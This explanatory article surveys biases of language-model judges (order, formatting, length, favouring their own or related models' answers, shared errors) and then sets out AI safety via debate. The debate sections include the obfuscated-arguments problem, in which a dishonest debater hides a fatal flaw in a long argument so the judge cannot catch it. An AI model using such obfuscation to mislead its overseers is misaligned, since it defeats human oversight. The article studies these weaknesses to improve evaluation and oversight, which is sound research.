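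Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content, whichever came first. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs to see whether people share this preference. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices are a weak benchmark.

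The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown for every maths question, but their scores fell to 0.25 and 0 for creative writing. Headings and lists make a technical answer easier to follow, so some of the preference behind a style score of 0.76 is probably reasonable. The preference still matters for benchmarks, because a model could climb a ranking by adding bullet points.

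### Why other studies still find strong order effects

On position, Soumik found almost nothing. No judge's score exceeded 0.04, and Soumik calls the bias negligible. Other studies from 2026 report much larger effects, partly because they test weaker judges. *PRIMEAPE* used real answers in seven languages and showed every pair in both orders. These are some of its results:

| Judge | First position wins in both orders | Second position wins in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
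|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 7.5% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve judges | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because a judge may also switch between a tie and a winner. A judge with a balanced score can still be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B favors neither position overall, yet nearly a third of its verdicts change when the answers swap places.

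Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because Llama-3.3-70B had almost no position bias in Soumik's test but chose the first position about ten times as often as the second in *PRIMEAPE*. GPT-4o likewise scored close to zero in Soumik's test but changed 21 verdicts per 100 in Lukassen and colleagues' study, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model. The results probably differ because Soumik's position test used identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that detects that the two texts are the same can declare a tie, so the test mostly measures whether the judge detects the match.

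Soumik's results on real answers fit this explanation. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Soumik had each judge compare the answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge. So order changed a fair number of verdicts, even for judges with a position score near zero.

Order sways verdicts most when the two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test of Jev, one of the decision models, in which reversing the order changed 46% of the verdicts Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of at least 0.9. A benchmark that compares two strong models on the same task will contain many close pairs, so any judge will look less steady on it than on a benchmark that sets good answers against bad ones.

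The prompt matters too. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave verdicts with little preparation, asking in both orders left 33% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties. Only 12% were ties when it had to reason step by step and score each answer against a rubric. The prompt for the decision models allows no written explanation, which may be one reason all eight show a position bias.

Some reported order effects include ordinary noise, meaning changes that would occur even if the same prompt were repeated. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI compared rendered scenes of hands handling objects, and between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences changed when the order was reversed. The low figures for 2026 judges exclude this noise, so they don't necessarily contradict the *CodeHOI* result. Before the noise was subtracted, the five 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues changed between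 4% and 15% of their verdicts after a swap, and between 2% and 9% when given the same prompt again. Without a repetition test, nobody can tell how much of the *CodeHOI* figure comes from order.

A reversal rate well above 50% points to position bias, because noise alone cannot push the expected rate past that level. A judge that chose at random would name a different winner after a swap half the time, and one that responded to content but wavered would do so less often. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first position with probability q would reverse its verdict whenever it picked the same position both times, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². With q = 0.88, that is about the rate observed for Gemma. The Llama and Qwen judges in the same study reversed 47.3% and 42.1% of their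 verdicts, which could be due to noise, position bias or a mixture.

Small samples add further uncertainty. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be due to chance.

### The arithmetic of a swap

Studies often report how frequently a judge picks the answer shown first and how frequently it picks the same answer in both orders. Together, these figures show in how many pairs order decides the verdict. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) used Microsoft's Phi-4 to judge which of two language models had written the better continuation of a web text. The judge answered with a single letter and no explanation. It chose the continuation shown first 58.1% of the time and picked the same continuation in both orders for 77.3% of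 pairs.

Let f be the share of pairs on which the first position wins in both orders, and s the share on which the second position does. Phi-4 almost never declared a tie, so these are the pairs on which the orders disagree:

f + s = 1 − 0.773 = 0.227

On the other 77.3% of pairs, the same continuation wins both times. It appears first in one order and second in the other, so the first position wins exactly half of those readings. Adding the pairs on which the first position wins both readings gives its overall share:

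0.581 = 0.773 / 2 + f

So f = 0.1945 and s = 0.0325, meaning that about 19% of pairs go to whichever continuation comes first and 3% to whichever comes second. The verdict therefore depends on order in more than a fifth of pairs, even though the first-position share of 58.1% is only slightly above 50%. In about six in seven of those order-dependent pairs, the first continuation wins.

Draxler and colleagues counted each disagreement as half a win for each model. This prevents order from favouring either model in the final ranking, but it takes twice as many calls and leaves 23% of pairs without a clear winner. Their judge always gave its most likely letter instead of drawing one at random, so random variation between repeated calls should account for little of the disagreement.

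### What the corrections fix

Soumik compared a bare judging prompt with eight corrections, four of which are covered in the main results. *Swapping* runs the judge in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. The *rubric* has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. *Step-by-step reasoning* has the judge write an analysis before its verdict, and the *combined* method uses all three.

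Each cell below gives the percentage of verdicts that match the human label, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one.

| Judge | Bare prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
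| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Swapping helped every judge slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only about 4% ties when given the bare prompt. When the two orders disagree, swapping records a tie, and on MT-Bench some of these ties match the human label. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so swapping turns one correct and one incorrect verdict into a wrong answer. Swapping is useful for ranking models over many questions, where position effects cancel out, but it does little for someone who needs to know which of two particular answers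 is better.

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it never scored below the bare prompt on either benchmark. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The rubric alone did little, and it lowered Llama's LLMBar score by eight points. With 400 pairs, most of the gains on MT-Bench are too small to distinguish from chance. Soumik's main test, which allows for the number of comparisons, supports three of them: the combined method for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. A simpler paired test supports only the two combined results.

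No correction reduced verbosity bias in every judge, and some made it worse. GPT-4o's bias was close to zero (−0.04) with the bare prompt but rose to +0.28 with the combined method. Longer instructions with criteria such as completeness and depth may encourage a judge to reward elaboration.

Length-controlled win rates, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. This adjustment can stop a model from rising in a ranking by being wordy, but it may also take away credit the model earned by giving fuller answers. It changes only the totals after judging, so it cannot correct individual verdicts. For formatting, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which removes the cue.

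Telling the judge to ignore a feature takes less effort, but it doesn't reliably work. All eight decision models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues showed position bias even though their prompt told them to ignore the order. Averaging their probabilities over both orders removes the bias because each answer appears once in each position. The effect of averaging on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 3.8, and only the largest gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

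### Consistent but wrong

That small gain in accuracy shows the limit of these corrections. Perplexity Decider, one of the decision models, repeated every verdict when rerun on the same pair, and it picked the same winner in both orders on 92% of pairs. But it chose the dataset's preferred answer only 75% of the time, and averaging over both orders barely changed that figure. Kev 4B, a smaller decision model, also repeated every verdict and was right on 65%. Some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones, so the true accuracy could be higher.

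If a judge makes the same arithmetic mistake in the bookshop problem, it will choose 295 regardless of that answer's position, formatting or length. Swapping the order of the answers cannot expose the error, because order did not cause it. Adding accuracy to the rubric will not help either unless it prompts the judge to redo the calculation.

A judge's explanation may not reveal that its verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, people read explanations without seeing the question or the answers, and tried to work out which answer each one supported. When the judge had wrongly chosen an answer that human raters rejected, 87% of the explanations pointed clearly to that answer and only 2% pointed to the right one.

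## Can a model judge its own work fairly?

A model can't reliably judge its own work fairly. Most current judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, although some of that preference is deserved and a few rank their own answers lower. Hiding the author's name does not solve the problem, partly because a model tends to approve mistakes it would make itself.

### Favouritism and shared mistakes

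Suppose a developer asks the chatbot that answered 295 to the bookshop problem to compare its answer with another chatbot's 280. It may choose 295 because the text reads like its own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, such as a smaller model from the same company trained on much of the same data.

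The chatbot may also add 100, 90 and 90 again, get 295 again, and so approve the answer. This is a *shared error* rather than favouritism, because the judge would approve 295 from any author. Removing names and disguising the writing style might prevent favouritism, but would not help a judge that cannot do the sum.

### How much of the preference is deserved?

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they often are better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks itself 70 times. If the answers were equally good, a fair judge would pick each model about 50 times, so the judge seems to have a bias of 20 points. But suppose neutral judges who read the same pairs pick that model's answers 62 times. Then 12 of the 20 points reflect quality, and only 8 are self-preference:

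self-preference = 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08

Measuring a model's bias towards its own answers requires knowing how often those answers are better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used tasks with known answers to check. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of the time those answers were better, according to the summary in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, Dani Roytburg and colleagues identified another reason that estimates of self-preference can be too high. A judge that cannot tell which answer to a hard question is better will still pick its own some of the time, and counting those guesses as favouritism overstates the bias. Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of the self-preference they observed to this uncertainty.

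Because medical advice rarely has a simple answer key, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how each model ranked its own answers with how other models ranked them, using the other models as the neutral standard. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The ranks below, derived from the reported win rates and mean ranks, show how differently quality and bias can combine in three of the models.

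| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven judges | Reported bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle, so most of its preference for its own answers is bias by this measure. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers almost never won, and it still rated them slightly too highly.

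Comparing the sizes of these biases is risky, however. The other judges already placed Opus second on average, so bias could raise its ranking of itself by only about one place, and it nearly did. The neutral standard is also only the opinion of other models, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a real merit that the other judges missed, the calculation would count that as bias.

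Whether a model appears to favor its own work also depends on the measure. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competition because it scored the other models even more harshly.

### Does a judge need to recognise itself?

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models could recognise their own text in tasks such as summarising news, and that models better at recognising it also preferred it more strongly. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, object that this kind of head-to-head test does not show whether a model favours its own text because it wrote it or because the text is better. Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that self-preference could arise without self-recognition, because judges favour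 text that they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own.

Chae and colleagues tested how models judge work that has no writing style to recognise. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

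Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero.

That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With them included, the average was 0.18. The exclusion is reasonable, because a judge that scores everything alike will seem generous to its own work whenever other judges rate that work poorly. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them also found no significant average preference, but it did find large differences between judges. An average near zero therefore does not show that each judge was fair.

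In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. For pairs that a judge had scored nearly equally without labels, the "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Who had actually made the selection barely affected the score. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six raised the scores of selections labelled "own" and lowered those of selections labelled "other", Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores.

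The effect was smaller when the models judged research proposals, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality, but the "own" label slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

Ansari and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they printed the name of the model above each medical answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results may be compatible. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that an answer was its own, but a judge shown a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" can identify the answer as its own only if it recognizes the name.

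Together, the experiments suggest that a judge can favour its own text even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote it, probably because of style or familiar reasoning. Naming the author seems to add a separate bias, which developers can easily avoid by leaving authorship out of the prompt.

### Testing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) tried to hold quality constant in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

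Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline: how often it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. The strongest bias belonged to LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan:

bias = 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307

LongCat picked its own answers 74% of the time, but only the 31 points above the 43% baseline count as bias. The baseline is below 50% because a comparison counts for neither answer if the judge's choice changes when the answers swap places.

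Eight of the 20 models were significantly biased in favour of their own work, nine were significantly biased against it, and three showed no significant bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own work, at −0.229.

A model's capability did not predict its bias. Thirteen of the models picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 0.024, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 0.226. In the medical study, the bias did not follow the quality of the answers either.

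The method has two weaknesses. First, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Random errors of that size could hardly produce LongCat's result. Second, both scorers may undervalue the same quality, which could contribute to that result.

Yang and colleagues also intended the baseline to remove any general preference for features such as length, but it does not. Either answer in an outside pair can be the one counted, so the baseline is in effect half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that writes long answers and prefers long answers from anyone would still appear to favour itself.

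To reduce the bias, the researchers asked the judge to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. Across four strongly biased models, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three must have fallen much less, by between a tenth and a fifth on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

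### Favouring relatives

*Who Judges Matters* measured family preference without letting any judge assess its own answers. Open-weight models from four families, all from 2024, compared one another's answers to 194 prompts. In the table, a family's support is the share of comparisons it won, counting a tie or a verdict that depended on the order of the answers as half a win.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Family preference, in points | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for the others |
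|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | about 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | about 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |

In the last column, the obvious comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair, although both judges added the same 7.6 points for related models. Qwen's good answers inflated its figure, and Yi's weak answers hid its bias.

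Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge when the text came from a model in the same family, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may also be better.

Koyama and colleagues found similar biases among 12 models that wrote and scored captions for 4,500 photographs. All 12 favoured their own captions. Models built on Qwen tended to favour one another's captions, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured those of two successors that had inherited parts of its training data or design.

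A judge's preference for its own model family is not always large enough to matter. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than other judges did, but one judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated every model about 1.2 points higher. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards models from the judge's own family after adjusting for how strict each judge was. *User as Code* (2026), which tests systems that remember facts about their users, replaced a same-family Gemini judge with Claude Opus 4.7 and got the same rankings, though many of the answers it tests are short facts, which leave little room for a judge's preferences.

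### When the checker makes the same mistake

One caption that Koyama and colleagues collected describes a pile of wood as beehives and mentions a beekeeper who is not in the photograph. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the caption and, as judge, gave it a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their own averages. This could be self-preference, but perhaps Gemini misidentified the wood both when writing the caption and when judging it.

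Rechecking only helps if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, express the benefit as a gain in accuracy. They assume that a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

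gain = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 3 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

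This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work as they go, so a second check repeats the first. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Checking also helps more on some tasks than on others. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic puzzles and maths than on factual questions. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. But a model that does not know the answer to a factual question cannot recognise it either. The bookshop problem falls in between. The only way to check the final addition is to do it again, but the checker can do that one step by itself.

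Their comparison between families is complicated because a strong model's few remaining mistakes are on hard problems, where any checker would struggle, while a weaker model from another family makes many mistakes that are easy to spot. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models that can read images answer questions about medical scans. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

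All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than comparable mistakes by other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it. When models tried to correct themselves over five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but approved, and at most 6% ended up right.

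Asking the model a narrower question worked better. When a fresh solution disagreed with the first answer, the researchers had the model identify which feature of the image would resolve the disagreement, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had approved, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. In the bookshop problem, this would mean asking only for the sum of 100, 90 and 90.

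These models were small, and medical images are hard for them, so larger models may do better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, review 30 documents and pieces of code that it had apparently written itself, each with five planted errors. Claude did not do significantly better in a new session than in the original conversation. GPT-5.4 reviewed about as well but found some different errors. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors combined, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

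Song could not show that the benefit came from using different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each model. Planted errors are also an imperfect test of blind spots, because they are not necessarily mistakes the author would make. A preregistered test in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined blind spots more directly. It found no clear sign that either of two models ranked items it had written less accurately than the other model did, but it could not rule this out.

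### What opposition can fix

If the same model plays both debaters and the judge, self-preference gives it no reason to choose one debater over the other, because it wrote both sides' speeches. This holds as long as the prompt does not label one side as the judge's own. If the debaters come from different model families and one is related to the judge, the judge may favour that debater.

Debate does not remove errors that all the models share. If the proposer, critic and judge all add 100, 90 and 90 to get 295, the critic has no objection to make and the judge has no reason to doubt the answer. Assigning one debater to defend 280 gives it a reason to look for the mistake, but someone must first suggest 280. Even then, a judge that makes the same mistake may reject a correct objection. Debate experiments often use a debater and judge from the same model family, as in the maths test by Elasky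 and colleagues, where one gpt-oss model judged another.

Taking the judge or critic from another model family may not solve the problem, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

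*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the remedy by replacing an auditor, a model that checks a proposed verdict on a factual claim, with a Gemma model from a different family. The change did not clearly affect the number of correct verdicts, and the Gemma auditor's errors still overlapped heavily with those of a judge from the same family as the models proposing verdicts. The errors of a smaller auditor from the original family overlapped less with the judge's, so a difference in family was a poor guide to whether two models' errors were independent.

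Changing the judge can still show whether a result depends on which model is judging. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) tested seven judges separately on debates among the same four models. Six ranked the debaters in the same order, while the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, failed to tell the debaters apart. The debaters ranged from Mistral 7B to the much stronger Mistral Large, so they were not hard to rank.

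Changing the judge can also mean changing its instructions. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt, one family of judges improved, but gpt-oss-20B got worse, partly because it more often returned verdicts the program could not read.

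## Why should an argument between models help a judge find the truth?

Debate should help because the opponent of a false answer needs to find only one false step and show it to the judge, and checking that step is easier for the judge than solving the whole problem. If the debaters are powerful enough, the judge can in theory settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. This fails when the opponent cannot find the false step or the judge does not recognise it. Later protocols let the honest side win some debates without finding the false step, but nobody has a general remedy for a judge that makes predictable mistakes.

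### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models debate, and the judge rules for whichever said the most useful true thing, even if both gave the same answer. Because one model's gain is the other's loss, each benefits from exposing the other's false statements. If the trainers instead tried to reward both models for honesty, the models could learn to agree on the same lie, because the trainers have no independent measure of honesty.

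The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for winning a debate, and two copies of a model trained to debate each other should learn to be honest, much as a model learns strong moves in Go by playing against itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

Debate doesn't obviously help a judge find the truth, since a lie told in seconds can take hours to refute. Irving and colleagues make refutation easier by letting one exposed flaw defeat a case, however many other arguments support it. This is nearly the reverse of the rule in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, where any unanswered argument counted as conceded. Irving and colleagues' rule also keeps debates short. Suppose one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first says that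 the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They stay on this point until one of them has no answer, rather than comparing every beach and temperature.

### Narrowing a calculation to one line

Suppose the bookshop has eight receipts, for 20, 30, 45, 20, 30, 20, 45 and 30 dollars. They come to 240 dollars, but Alice claims 255 and Bob disputes it. In each round, Alice splits the disputed total into two smaller totals that must add up to it, and Bob chooses which one to dispute.

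| Round | Alice's disputed claim | Her split | True totals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight receipts come to 255 | 115 + 140 | 115 and 125 | Receipts 5 to 8 |
| 2 | Receipts 5 to 8 come to 140 | 50 + 90 | 50 and 75 | Receipts 7 and 8 |
| 3 | Receipts 7 and 8 come to 90 | 60 + 30 | 45 and 30 | Receipt 7 |

The judge looks at receipt 7, sees 45 instead of 60, and rules for Bob. The judge only had to do three additions and check one receipt. Doubling the number of receipts adds only one round, so about a million receipts would take 20 additions. Alice can choose where to hide the extra 15 dollars, but she has to put them somewhere. If she had claimed 240 and split it honestly, the last receipt would have proved her right whichever halves Bob disputed.

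Bob's job is easy here because he can add up the receipts himself. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting all the prime numbers below some enormous number. The judge again checks only simple sums and, at the end, whether one number is prime. The debaters need to know how many primes lie in each range, and the theory assumes they do, even though working this out could take them impossibly long.

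### What the complexity result says

To find out how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a procedure H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

| Arrangement | The answer is yes if | Questions it can settle |
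|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One adviser | some statement x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two statements | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many statements | some x₀ exists such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, giving H = 1 | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions whose yes answers have a proof that the judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a board game with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

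A single adviser can do more than the comparison with NP suggests. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that one adviser can also reach PSPACE if the judge asks it randomly chosen questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result fails when the answer depends on a "black box", something the judge can consult but cannot write out as a formula. Human judgement is such a black box, and competition between two advisers still works when the answer depends on one.

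The PSPACE result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge applies H without error.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and always play their best move.
- Training finds this best play and keeps it. The models might instead become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again.
- Debaters can break the question down into steps that the judge can check. This is easier for a sum than for a decision that weighs many kinds of evidence.
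- Debaters cannot fake the evidence they show.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the rest to be tested by experiment. In their own small experiment, an image classifier judged handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the judge only had to decide between two digits, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. This second figure is the fairer one to compare with the 59.4%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, so the experiment tested misleading selection more than outright lying.

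### Flaws that nobody can find

For *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for their opponent to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, and splits her claim into "no factors below X" and "no factors above X". She and her opponent, Bob, both know that at least one half is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor. He has to guess at this split and at every later one. Almost every small range that the judge could check at the end contains no factors, so Alice nearly always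 wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has introduced enough false claims to support almost anything.

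The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and each has an independent 99.99% chance of being right. The whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. If the chance per step is 99.9%, that drops to about 37%. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find them all correct in both cases.

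Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random numbers.

### Writing out every step

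Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads it all and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer claim "no factors below X" without showing the work, because she would have to write out the check for every number in the range.

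There is a proof that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The proof assumes that an argument of manageable length exists and that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step.

Since people disagree, another version has Alice predict how many would accept a step. In one example, she reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, predicting that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to 75%. This version saves work only if small errors in the predictions can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

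The main drawback of an argument that people can check is its length. A model may reach an answer in a few steps, using concepts that take a person many pages to check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument may be far too long for the model to write.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

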